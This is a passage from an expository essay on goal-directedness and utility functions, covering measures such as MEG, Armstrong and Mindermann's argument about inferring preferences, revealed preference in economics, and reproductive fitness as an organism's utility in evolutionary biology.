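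The comparison doesn't depend on how a system works inside. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which only reacts to the current position. A description of its weights would be enormous, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". A thermostat also has so few possible actions that knowing its goal does little to narrow them down.

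A fully general version allows every computable device and weights each one by the length of its program. One of these programs contains a general-purpose planner, so a device can imitate any agent with a fixed amount of extra description. Dewey's construction lets an agent imitate any device in the same way. Neither description can then outperform the other by more than a constant, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also counts computing time. This creates the opposite bias, in favour of agents, because it penalises devices for their calculations but doesn't penalise agents for their planning. To correct this, they suggest doubling the penalty for complicated goals.

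### Measuring a goal against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure that compares a goal with random behaviour instead of with a rival device. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time.

We first choose a decision (which way the mouse goes) and a variable that its utility may depend on (whether it gets the cheese). Let the utility be 1 with cheese and −1 without. We then ask how a mouse with this utility would behave at each level of competence, and assume the most random behaviour that reaches that level. For a single decision, this gives

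P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action).

When β is 0 the mouse goes left or right at random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. With β = ln 2, going towards the cheese has a weight of 2 and going away has a weight of 1/2, so the mouse goes towards it with probability 0.8. That is the best fit to our mouse. The average log probability of its choices is then

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50,

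compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a coin toss. The difference of 0.19 is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. We can read the score as evidence per decision. After 20 decisions like these, the odds that the cheese model is better than coin tosses will typically be about 47 to 1.

Multiplying the utilities by ten leaves the score unchanged, because β shrinks to compensate. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, with a negative β, because MEG measures how well the cheese predicts what the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark cases where the mouse does worse than chance.

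If we don't know the utility function, we can search a class of them for the one that gives the highest score. If utility can depend on the mouse's own actions, that class includes the constructed functions of the previous section, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting utility depend only on other variables, such as the state of the world. They point out that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be uninformative.

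The search can also find the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region on a windy grid beside a cliff, and the researchers enlarged the region from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for its actual reward function fell, because a larger region is easier to reach by luck. But the highest score over all functions in the class stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward function did.

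MEG does not compare the utility description with a rival description of the system as a device, so a simple reflex can get the maximum score. A thermostat would get it if each of its actions were the only best one for keeping the room at the right temperature. The score also covers only the situations that the agent encounters, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment.

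Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), sample policies in two ways, one of which tends to produce more goal-directed policies, and measure a policy's goal-directedness by the ratio of its probabilities under the two. Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), separate willingness from ability. Suppose an agent that measures blocks badly could build a tower of height 10 by using its abilities fully, and random moves would produce a height of 2. If the agent builds to 6, it scores 0.5 because it has covered half the distance between them. This measure presupposes a goal, so it can't be used to determine whether the agent has a utility function of its own.

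*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also examines the agent's internal representations. One reason it gives is that a 2025 result by Alexis Bellot and colleagues limits what we can infer about an agent's goals when its model of the world is wrong. For example, a mouse with a bad map may seem to want to avoid cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that no such measure can be objective. Some of their examples are less damaging than they suggest. They argue that if there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. But MEG is zero in that case, which is correct because the behaviour is no evidence either way. Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want cheese,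 this particular cheese, or anything that relieves hunger, and the windy grid experiment confirms that a search can settle on the wrong level of detail. We can sometimes separate these goals by changing the environment, for example by offering bread, but there will always be finer distinctions that we haven't tested.

They also doubt that inspecting a system's internals would reveal its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and used a classifier to try to identify the task from the raw weights. It did no better than chance. This result is a reason not to assume that a goal will be recognisable in a network's weights, but it is weak evidence about larger systems, and they acknowledge that the choice of classifier might explain the failure.

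### The same behaviour with opposite preferences

Besides predicting an agent's behaviour, we might want to use a utility function to find out what the agent wants, perhaps to help it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing the agent's behaviour and preferring simple explanations of it are not enough for this.

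They divide an agent into a reward function R, which covers what it wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A perfectly rational planner always picks the best policy, and a human planner makes mistakes. Given a policy π, we want to find the pair (p, R) that produced it. But any reward function will do, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and returns π. Suppose a crow always takes fish over berries. Three accounts of it are:

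- The crow is rational and values fish more than berries.
- The crow is anti-rational. It values berries more than fish, and always picks the option it values least.
- The crow values nothing and follows the rule "take the fish".

All three predict the same choices in every situation, so observing the crow for longer doesn't help. Preferring simpler pairs doesn't rule out the last two either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any pair that fits the crow yields its policy in one short step, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. We can turn the policy into a degenerate pair in another short step, either by combining a reward of zero with a planner that always returns the policy, or by using a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit the crow.

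They argue that the pair we would consider sensible for a human is more complicated, because it has to specify all our biases. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. But even if the sensible pair were the simplest, reversing both the planner and the reward function would give a pair of about the same length. Someone who acted on the reversed preferences would harm the crow as much as possible.

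Daniel Kokotajlo replied on LessWrong in 2019 that the argument proves too much. Similar degenerate divisions exist when we divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics. A related reply is that the rule-following pair may be simple only because its rule has a search inside it. If the shortest program for a chess player's policy searches for winning moves, then the shortest description of the "fixed rule" contains that search too. Fernandez's criterion is about how the shortest program works, so it can still distinguish the chess player from the twitching robot.

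Neither reply removes the reversed pair, and looking inside the crow might not either. An engineer can write the same chess program to maximise a score or to minimise its negative, so we can't tell from the sign of the stored number which outcome is good for the program. We have to assume that agents mostly pursue what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption, and suggest that people share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. A very modest assumption is enough to settle the sign, but separating a person's biases from unusual tastes takes much stronger ones.

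All three accounts predict the same next choice for the crow, so a biologist who only wants to predict that choice can use any of them. The differences matter if she wants to help the crow, or to predict what it would do if it became better at planning.

### Is prediction enough?

Many economists think a utility function only needs to predict behaviour. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. For example, we can predict an expert billiards player's shots by supposing that he solves equations, even though he doesn't. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), arguing that economic models make no claims about the brain, so evidence about the brain can't refute them.

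The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose a crow picks a box of grain over a box of fish because someone swapped the contents while it wasn't looking. If we infer its preferences from its choice alone, we'll wrongly conclude that it prefers grain. We can avoid this by describing the options as the crow sees them, but that relies on a fact about its mind. Johanna Thoma accepts this point in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) but thinks it is a small concession, because economists may need to refer to beliefs to describe the options but can still treat preference itself as a pattern in choices.

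Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend mental states more strongly in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016). Physicists believe in electrons because their best theories need them, and Dietrich and List think we should believe in preferences for the same reason. But they deny that explanations in terms of brain processes should replace those in terms of mental states. Their view is therefore weaker than the mechanism reading, because it allows that a crow could really prefer fish even if no signal in its brain corresponded to a utility of 1.

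The two sides disagree most when circumstances change. A crow that compares meals and a crow that repeats whatever worked last time may behave identically for years, then differ when the fish disappear. Friedman's followers can rightly say that more observations would reveal the difference, but those observations come after the change, so anyone who needs a prediction beforehand has a good reason to care about the mechanism.

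How we interpret utilities also affects what advice decision theory can give. On the mentalist reading, utilities are real mental states that exist before the choice, so "maximise expected utility" is substantive advice, and utilities can help to explain what someone did. On the behaviourist reading, we construct utilities from preferences that already satisfy the axioms. Anyone with such preferences is already maximising expected utility, so the advice amounts to keeping one's preferences consistent. Samir Okasha argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2016) that the mentalist reading is better for describing people, but that we can't do without the behaviourist one when we want to say how they ought to choose.

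Daniel Dennett took a middle position in *Real Patterns* (1991). He held that a pattern in some data is real if it allows a description shorter than the data. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a group of five cells called a glider moves diagonally. The rules are defined only in terms of cells, but someone who knows about gliders can predict the grid with far less work. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are real in the same way, whether or not the brain has a separate part for each. Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues both cite him as their starting point.

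On this view, several patterns can be real at once, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reveals only the relation between a system and our model of it. Some models are still better than others. Suppose a shopper always spends half her money on apples and half on bread. She always passes GARP, because she buys what someone would buy to maximise the number of bags of apples multiplied by the number of loaves. As long as she is spending a budget, the spending rule and the utility function predict the same baskets, and the rule is simpler. But if she is offered a free choice between 6 bags with 6 loaves and 4 bags with 10 loaves, the utility function predicts that she'll take the second basket, because 40 is more than 36, while the spending rule makes no prediction.

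## Can reproductive fitness serve as an organism's utility function?

Fitness works well as a utility function in simple cases, because natural selection favours the type of organism with the most offspring on average, just as an expected utility maximiser picks the gamble with the highest average utility. It is harder to say what an organism maximises when it may breed more than once, when it can help its relatives, or when the same drought affects the whole population.

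### From offspring to reproductive value

Suppose crows reproduced asexually and each crow's luck was independent of the others'. In a large population, good and bad luck would nearly cancel out, so a type that leaves 1.2 offspring on average would multiply by about 1.2 each generation. Robson and Robalino derive expected utility from this. If f(r) is the expected number of offspring from an amount of food r, selection favours the type that chooses the gamble with the highest average f(r), so f serves as the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

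This makes selection neutral about risks in the number of offspring, but rarely about risks in the amount of food. If a crow that eats no fish, one fish or two can expect 0, 1.5 or 2 chicks, then one fish for certain is better than an even chance of two or none, which gives an expected 1 chick. In a hard winter, when one fish barely keeps the crow alive, the numbers might be 0, 0.2 and 2, and the gamble would be better because it still gives an expected 1 chick. Robson and Robalino show that a type that detects such changes and adjusts its attitude to risk grows faster in number than any type with a fixed attitude.

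An animal that may breed again also has to stay alive. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher dealt with this by using reproductive value, which measures how much an individual contributes to the gene pool of distant generations. Suppose that crows raise no young at age one, one at age two and two at age three, counting only young that reach age one themselves. Half of them survive from each age to the next, and none lives past three. A one-year-old can then expect 0 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1 young in its lifetime, so the population stays constant. We can work out reproductive values backwards from the last age:

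- Age three: 2
- Age two: 1 + ½ × 2 = 2
- Age one: 0 + ½ × 2 = 1

Suppose a two-year-old could raise 1.5 young instead of 1 by working harder, but this would cut its chance of surviving the year from 0.5 to 0.2. Its reproductive value would be 1.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.9 instead of 2, so a crow that maximised this year's brood would make the wrong choice.

Reproductive value has the same form as a value function, with surviving young in place of reward. It ranks states, such as being two years old and well fed, by the surviving young likely to follow from them. In a growing population, young born later must be discounted because they make up a smaller share of the total. An animal such as a crow does not need to do this calculation for a biologist to assign these values to its states.

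### Grafen's maximising agent

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to establish when selection produces organisms that act as if they were maximising something. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999), he argued that the analogy between organisms and maximising agents is central to Darwinism, and that biologists should derive it from genetics instead of assuming it.

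His project connects two pieces of mathematics. One is the Price equation, which describes how the frequency of a gene changes:

w̄Δp = Cov(pᵢ, wᵢ) + E(wᵢΔpᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the gene's frequency within individual i, wᵢ is the number of i's gametes (eggs or sperm) that end up in offspring, and w̄ is the average of wᵢ. The last term is usually close to zero if inheritance is fair. Suppose two of four crows carry a gene, and carriers have three successful gametes each while the others have one. The covariance is 0.5 and w̄ is 2, so the gene's frequency rises by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75.

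The other piece is an optimisation programme, the problem of finding which φ in the set Φ of possible bodies and behaviours maximises f(φ). It contains no genes or generations, and we can write it down without claiming that any animal has solved it.

Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, takes f to be the number of successful gametes and defines two conditions. There is "no scope for selection" if no gene frequency, and no weighted sum of gene frequencies, is changing. There is "no potential for selection" if no individual could do better with another φ from the set. Suppose a genetic score is 1 for one crow and 0 for all the others. If this score isn't changing, that crow must be exactly as successful as the average. If the same is true of every crow, they are all equally successful. If the second condition also holds, none of them could do better, so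 every crow is solving the optimisation programme.

This differs from the older idea that selection always raises a population's mean fitness, which is how biologists long read Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection". Mean fitness can fall, and Grafen thinks it was the wrong quantity anyway, because it ranks gene frequencies in a population, whereas biologists who call a trait optimal are comparing an individual's options.

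The simplest version of the argument assumes that a crow's success depends only on its own traits, and its traits only on its genes. It also makes the strong assumption that a score can single out one crow. Suppose that crows with two different versions of a gene leave twice as many offspring as crows with two copies of the same version. The versions can settle at 50 per cent each, leaving half the crows in every generation at a disadvantage. A score that rises with the number of copies of either version can't pick out the successful crows, because they have one copy while the others have none or two. Gene frequencies have stopped changing even though half the population isn't maximising anything.

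### Helping relatives

A crow that helps its sister to breed may raise fewer chicks of its own and still spread its genes. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton found the condition for this. If helping costs the helper c offspring and gives the relative b, a gene for helping spreads when

rb > c,

where r is the relatedness of the two. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, treats r as a statistic: the chance that a helper's partner is also a helper, minus the chance that a non-helper's partner is. For full sisters it is ½.

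The rule follows from this definition. Helpers always lose c, and their probability of receiving b is higher than that of non-helpers by r. Their average advantage is therefore rb − c.

Suppose b = 3 and c = 1. The table shows how many offspring a crow gains or loses compared with breeding without giving or receiving help. The last column adds half of her sister's gain or loss, which gives the crow's inclusive fitness.

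| Crow | Sister | Crow's offspring | Inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Helps | 2 | 3 |
| Helps | Doesn't help | −1 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't help | Helps | 3 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't help | Doesn't help | 0 | 0 |

If the crow cared only about her own offspring, she would do better not to help, whatever her sister did. Measured by inclusive fitness, helping is better by 0.5 in both cases, which equals rb − c. An agent that maximised inclusive fitness would therefore help whenever selection favours helping. In 2006 Grafen extended his general results to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as approximately the quantity being maximised, provided that the effects of different individuals on one another's fitness add together.

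### When benefits interact

These effects often aren't additive. Suppose helping costs 2 instead of 1, but two sisters who both help can drive off hawks and raise 1.5 extra chicks each. Without this bonus, helping wouldn't spread, because rb is only 1.5. With the bonus, a rare helper's sister has a 50% chance of also being a helper, so the helper gains 0.5 × (3 + 1.5) − 2 = 0.25 on average. Non-helpers gain almost nothing, so helping spreads.

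| Crow | Sister | Crow's offspring | Inclusive fitness | Grafen's 1979 utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Helps | 2.5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| Helps | Doesn't help | −2 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Doesn't help | Helps | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't help | Doesn't help | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An inclusive fitness maximiser surrounded by non-helpers wouldn't help, because helping would yield −0.5 and not helping would yield 0. It treats its sister's behaviour as fixed, so it overlooks that helpers tend to have sisters who help.

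The last column uses a different utility function, which Grafen proposed in 1979. It gives a weight of 1 − r to the number of offspring the crow actually has, and r to the number she would have if her sister acted as she does. By this measure helping is always better here, which agrees with the evolutionary result. The philosophers Samir Okasha and Johannes Martens showed in 2016 that this agreement holds with or without a bonus.

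In the earlier game without a bonus, both utility functions predict the same behaviour. One describes a crow that cares about her sister's chicks. The other describes a crow that cares only about her own chicks but acts as if her sister might copy her.

Paternotte shows that Grafen's function works for every game with two players and two possible acts. Suppose that two animals get 2 each if both choose H, 1 each if both choose L, and nothing if they differ. Among unrelated animals, H spreads if more than a third of them already play it. With a relatedness of ¼, the threshold falls to 22 per cent because relatives tend to choose the same act. Grafen's function gives this lower threshold, but inclusive fitness multiplies every payoff by 1 + r and so leaves the threshold at a third.

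Paternotte also argues that Grafen's function fails in a game with three acts, but the example doesn't show this. Animals carry two copies of a gene (type A), one (B) or none (S). Against partners of types A, B and S respectively, A gets 4, 2 and 0, B gets 3, 2 and 1, and S always gets 2. With Grafen's function, everyone playing A is an equilibrium at any relatedness r. Paternotte contrasts this with evolution, where A's advantage depends on r. But r affects only how common the gene must be before A does best. Once nearly everyone is an A, the other types can't invade at any relatedness, which agrees with the equilibrium. If p is the frequency of the gene, Grafen's function even gives the correct fitness for every type: 4r + 4(1 − r)p for A, 1 + r + 2(1 − r)p for B, and 2 for S. This is because each payoff is linear in the partner's number of copies. With other payoffs the function could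 give the wrong fitness, since a relative of a B may carry two copies or none.

Another response is to generalise Hamilton's rule to rB > C, which holds whether or not payoffs add up. B and C are now statistical estimates of how well the partner's genes and the individual's own genes predict its success. In our hawk example, B is 3.5 and C is 1.5 when helpers are rare, but B is 4 and C is 1 when nearly everyone helps. They change because helpers meet more often, even though the effects of helping stay the same. Okasha therefore objects that an individual has no control over B and C, so they can't describe its goal. Paternotte replies that r is also a population statistic, and that some economic theories let utility depend on what would have happened after a different choice. This is a reasonable defence of calling the result a utility function. But if we have to re-estimate its values whenever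 the population changes, the function is closer to notation than to a compact prediction.

In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) accept that nobody has proved that organisms maximise inclusive fitness in a fully general model. They defend inclusive fitness as a practical framework that the study of social behaviour can hardly do without. *The inclusive fitness controversy* distinguishes using this framework from claiming that real organisms come close to maximising inclusive fitness. It is sceptical of that claim, because how far selection can improve a trait depends on the trait's genetics, the stability of the environment and chance.

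### When everyone has the same luck

So far each individual's luck has been independent. Suppose instead that good and bad years are equally likely, and that a risky type of crow leaves 3 offspring in good years and 0.5 in bad ones, while a safe type always leaves 1.4. For simplicity, each generation lasts a year.

If each risky crow has its own good and bad years, the risky type multiplies by (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75 a year and outgrows the safe type, which multiplies by 1.4. If all risky crows have good and bad years together, their population triples in a good year and halves in a bad one. A good year and a bad year together multiply it by 1.5, so it typically grows by a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22, a year. After ten good years and ten bad ones, the risky type has grown 58-fold and the safe type 837-fold.

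The risky type's average size after 20 years is still 1.75²⁰, or about 73,000 times its original size, but a few very lucky runs account for most of this average. The risky type needs at least 12 good years out of 20 to end up larger than the safe type, which happens about a quarter of the time. Over 200 years, the chance that it ends up larger falls to about 2 per cent.

Both gambles give a single crow an even chance of 3 or 0.5 offspring, but their evolutionary worth depends on whether other crows share its luck. *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (Robson 1996) showed that selection therefore favours types that are less averse to independent risks than to shared ones. Such preferences violate expected utility theory, and can even favour a gamble with worse odds of reaching any given number of offspring. For example, a type that leaves 2.9 or 0.4 offspring with independent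 luck grows by a factor of 1.65 a year, and outgrows one that leaves 3 or 0.5 with shared luck.

In a 1999 paper, Grafen tries to preserve the idea that individuals are maximisers by measuring an individual's offspring as a share of the next generation. One chick in a population of ten is 10 per cent of the total, while 1,000 chicks in a population of a million are 0.1 per cent. Each offspring is therefore worth more in a bad year, when there are fewer others.

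To apply this to our crows, suppose that each one decides independently whether to take the risky option, and does so with probability q. The whole population then multiplies by 1.4 + 1.6q in good years and 1.4 − 0.9q in bad ones. Typical growth is fastest when q is about 0.34, which gives multipliers of 1.944 and 1.094 and growth of about 1.46 a year, better than the purely safe type. Compared with the average crow, one that takes the risk can then expect

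½ × 3/1.944 + ½ × 0.5/1.094 = 1,

and one that plays safe can expect

½ × 1.4/1.944 + ½ × 1.4/1.094 = 1.

Neither a crow that takes the risky option nor one that takes the safe option could increase its expected share by switching, so each is maximising. But this works only if mutations can produce any mixture of the two options. If the only types are always risky and always safe, a risky crow in a safe population can expect 1.75/1.4 = 1.25 times the average share, yet its descendants will almost certainly make up a shrinking share of the population. Even when Grafen's solution works, the outcomes in the utility function have to include how everyone else fared.

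### The dispute over continuous time

The economists Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes argued in 2013 that shared and independent risk differ only if time is divided into separate generations. According to Robson and Robalino, Robatto and Szentes supposed that births occur continuously, at a rate of r₁ in one environment and r₂ in another. A population that spends time T₁ in the first environment and T₂ in the second grows by a factor of e^(r₁T₁ + r₂T₂). Growth therefore depends on the average of the two rates, whether or not the risk is shared.

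This model assumes that fertility and mortality don't change with age, so a newborn is as fertile as an adult. Robson and Larry Samuelson showed in 2019 that the difference generally returns if these rates do change with age, for example if animals have to mature before they breed. Selection then usually favours independent risk.

In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes (2017) later distinguished changes in birth and death rates from natural disasters, which reduce a population instantly. In their model, animals evolve the same tolerance for shared and independent changes in rates, but less tolerance for shared disasters than for independent ones. Suppose each crow has a 9 per cent chance of dying in a storm each year. If the deaths are independent, the population loses 9 per cent a year. If a storm comes one year in ten and kills 90 per cent of all crows,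 each crow faces the same risk, but the long-run loss is equivalent to about 21 per cent a year.

Some evidence suggests that people distinguish between the two kinds of risk. Robson and Robalino describe a 2024 experiment by Ryan Oprea and Robalino in which subjects stacked up to 50 boxes and a laser fired at a random height. Subjects earned money for each box if the laser missed their stack and nothing if it hit. The best choice for someone indifferent to risk was 25 boxes, and subjects playing alone chose 19.5 on average. They chose slightly fewer when 30 other people faced the same laser, even if their choice didn't affect the others' earnings. The extra caution disappeared when the subject's stack hung from the ceiling, so that the laser tended to miss it when it hit the others. The theory concerns risks shared by a large population, so it applies to a group of 31 only if people follow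 a rule of thumb that evolved for larger groups. The result fits Robson's prediction, but the effect was small and other social attitudes to risk might explain it.

### One agent with one goal?

The success of a behaviour often depends on how common it is, which biologists call frequency dependence. Suppose two crows compete for a fish. An aggressive crow gains 2 against a peaceful one, which gets nothing. Two peaceful crows gain 1 each, and two aggressive ones lose 1 each. Aggression spreads until half the crows are aggressive, when both types average 0.5, although every crow would get 1 if all were peaceful.

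Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, doubts that selection maximises anything closely related to fitness in cases like this. That is a good objection to treating the population as a maximiser, but an individual crow can still have a fixed utility for each of the four possible encounters. When half the others are aggressive, both behaviours give it the same expected utility. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* takes a similar approach, with a fitness function that depends on the strategy most of the population already uses. A strategy is stable if, when most of the population uses it, no rare mutant would spread better than it does.

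This applies to populations in which the frequencies of different types have stopped changing. But if each of three types beats one of the others and loses to the other, their frequencies may keep cycling, and at any moment most individuals may be behaving in a way that isn't best for them.

Different behaviour can also benefit different genes in the same body. Suppose a crow could give up one chick so that a half-brother with the same mother but a different father could raise three more. A gene the crow inherited from its mother has a ½ chance of being in the half-brother, so helping is worth ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and would spread the gene. A gene from the crow's father has no chance of being there through shared descent, so helping is worth −1. Averaged over all the crow's genes, relatedness is ¼ and helping is worth ¼ × 3 − 1 = −0.25. All three calculations apply Hamilton's rule correctly, but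 they imply different goals for the same bird. If genes from both parents influence its behaviour, the crow may not maximise any of the three quantities.

*Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* recommends asking what a single gene is "trying to do" in such cases and combining the answer with formal population genetics. This approach can explain why the two sets of genes have opposite effects, but it treats the body as containing at least two agents.

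### Okasha and his critics

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha asks when biologists are justified in describing organisms as agents with goals. According to Veit's *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (2021), Okasha distinguishes between treating an organism as an agent and treating natural selection as one. He thinks treating natural selection as an agent probably does more harm than good, but treating an organism as one is often useful if it has what he calls unity of purpose. This means that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, and so have "complementary rather than antagonistic functions". To the extent that its traits didn't evolve this way, we can't think of the organism as an agent. A crow whose maternal and paternal genes have opposing effects on helping lacks unity of purpose in that respect, though it may still have it when looking for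 food.

Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, objected that Okasha pays too much attention to whether organisms really are agents and too little to how biologists use the idea. All models contain fictions. For example, biologists sometimes treat the size of a rabbit population as a complex number, although no real population contains an imaginary number of rabbits. To work out the best value of a trait, a biologist has to specify whose goal it serves, and people find many logical problems easier when they think about agents with goals. Gardner stresses that this reasoning does not require the trait to have reached its best value.

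Gardner also argues that, under Fisher's theorem, the individual organism is the agent and its goal is fitness, or inclusive fitness when relatives interact. Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. Veit agrees, and adds that it is Gardner, despite his appeal to science, who relies on a priori arguments. The criticism is fair because the theorem describes how fitness changes and contains nothing about agents or goals. But Gardner's argument from usefulness doesn't depend on Fisher, and we can test it by checking whether biologists who think in terms of agents make better predictions.

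Gardner's own treatment of groups shows the limits of this argument. When the members of a group are genetically identical, as the cells of a body nearly are, what is best for the individual is also best for the group. A white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium can be described as maximising its own inclusive fitness or as carrying out part of the body's response to infection. Gardner considers both descriptions valid because they make the same predictions. We can therefore use whichever is more convenient, but we can't tell from successful predictions whether the cell or the body is the agent.

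Veit thinks researchers should have evidence about how selection acts before they treat something as an agent. He says that treating a beehive as an agent often became useful only after an enormous amount of research into how selection had shaped hives. Gardner is willing to start with the agent, because doing so may help researchers decide what to look for.

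## Why would natural selection produce preferences, and for what?

A biologist can call a white blood cell an agent without supposing that it wants anything. Economists who study evolution ask when an animal with preferences would leave more offspring than one that follows fixed instructions. They usually answer that past selection and the animal's senses supply different information, and that a preference is a way of combining the two.

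### Two sources of information

In 1994 the economist Ken Binmore compared evolution and the individual to a principal and an agent, such as the owner of a firm and her manager. The manager knows how the business runs from day to day and how hard he works. The owner sees only the profits, so she designs a contract that rewards him for raising them. Robson and Robalino put evolution in the owner's place. Over many generations selection has favoured diets that help crows to reproduce, while the individual crow can see where this week's berries are.

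Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, use talk of design as shorthand for a population with heritable utility functions, in which the ones that lead to the most offspring take over. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, add that this is an unusual principal-agent problem, because selection shapes the animal's desires, whereas an owner has to take her manager's desires as given. There is also no conflict of interest over the information. The only difficulty is that a crow doesn't hatch knowing what could be learned from its ancestors' survival.

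If the crow knew why food matters, it would need only a desire for offspring, and could work out what to eat. At the opposite extreme, selection might have fixed the right action for every situation the crow could meet. Rayo and Robson write down a utility function for this case, with 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for anything else. Like Dewey's construction, it is a list of instructions written as a utility function. A utility for things like food is useful only when the animal doesn't know why food matters and no fixed list covers the situations it will face. In Robson and Robalino's foraging model, for instance, a fixed list would be enough if each food stayed equally easy to find in the same places for long enough.

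### Robson's bandit

An animal in a changing world also has to learn. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studied this with a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two gambles whose odds the animal doesn't know. His first result is that an animal can adapt quickly to any odds if its utility for each outcome comes from the expected offspring that outcome produces and it follows a simple rule of thumb. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, describes the rule, which requires no beliefs about probabilities. The animal tries the two options in turn and tracks the difference in total utility between them. When the difference passes a set size, it sticks with the leading option.

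Robson's second result is the converse. Any rule that leads to the best choice whatever the odds must have this same utility function implicit in it, in the sense that the animal's choices reveal it. Suppose again that no fish, one fish and two fish lead to 0, 1.5 and 2 expected chicks for the fishing crow. One pool always yields one fish, and another yields two fish 60 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. The second pool gives more fish on average (1.2 against 1) but fewer expected chicks (1.2 against 1.5). A crow would therefore tend to settle at the right pool if it added up expected chicks, but at the wrong one if it added up fish. Any utility function that differs from expected chicks by more than a change of scale or starting point will likewise rank some pair of gambles wrongly.

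### Why not simply want offspring?

Robson and Robalino argue that an animal has too few offspring to learn from. This is their answer to why an animal would not simply want offspring, if offspring are what count, and treat food as a means to that end. Suppose option A gives one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, while option B gives one with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3. A creature tries each option once and commits to whichever gave more, tossing a coin if they tie. A gives more with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The two tie with probability 4/9, and half of the ties go to A. The creature therefore commits to A with probability 2/3 and to B, which gives fewer offspring on average, with probability 1/3.

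More trials would improve the creature's choice only slowly. After three trials of each option, it will have had nine offspring on average and will still choose B 21 per cent of the time. A creature with an inborn preference for A never chooses B and has 5/3 offspring on average, compared with 14/9 for one that commits to an option after a single trial of each. If these two types start out equally common, the type with the inborn preference will be about four times as numerous as the other after 20 generations.

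Food, by contrast, gives an animal feedback many times a day, so it makes sense to learn from meals instead of chicks. But an animal could still value meals only as a means. Rayo and Robson explain why it would want food for its own sake. They prove that, under certain conditions, an animal will choose the best action given both sources of information if its utility is the number of its offspring plus a bonus that depends on the action.

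Suppose a crow's own experience suggests that a fatty fish is worth 0.1 chicks, while the effect on its ancestors shows that the true figure is 0.3. The risk of flying to get the fish reduces the crow's expected offspring by 0.2 chicks. A crow that wanted only chicks would stay at home, because 0.1 is less than 0.2. If it also has a taste for fatty fish worth 0.2 chicks, it values the fish at 0.3 in total and goes. By its own estimate, this crow is sacrificing offspring for food. On average it has more offspring as a result, but only as long as its estimate is wrong in the way that the taste corrects.

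### The steak in view

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) work out how large such a taste should be. In their model, an animal deciding whether to eat uses imperfect signals to form an estimate, t, of how much eating would raise its chance of surviving to reproduce. Survival has a utility of 1, and eating itself has a utility of y. If the estimates were always right, the best y would be 0 and the animal would eat only to survive.

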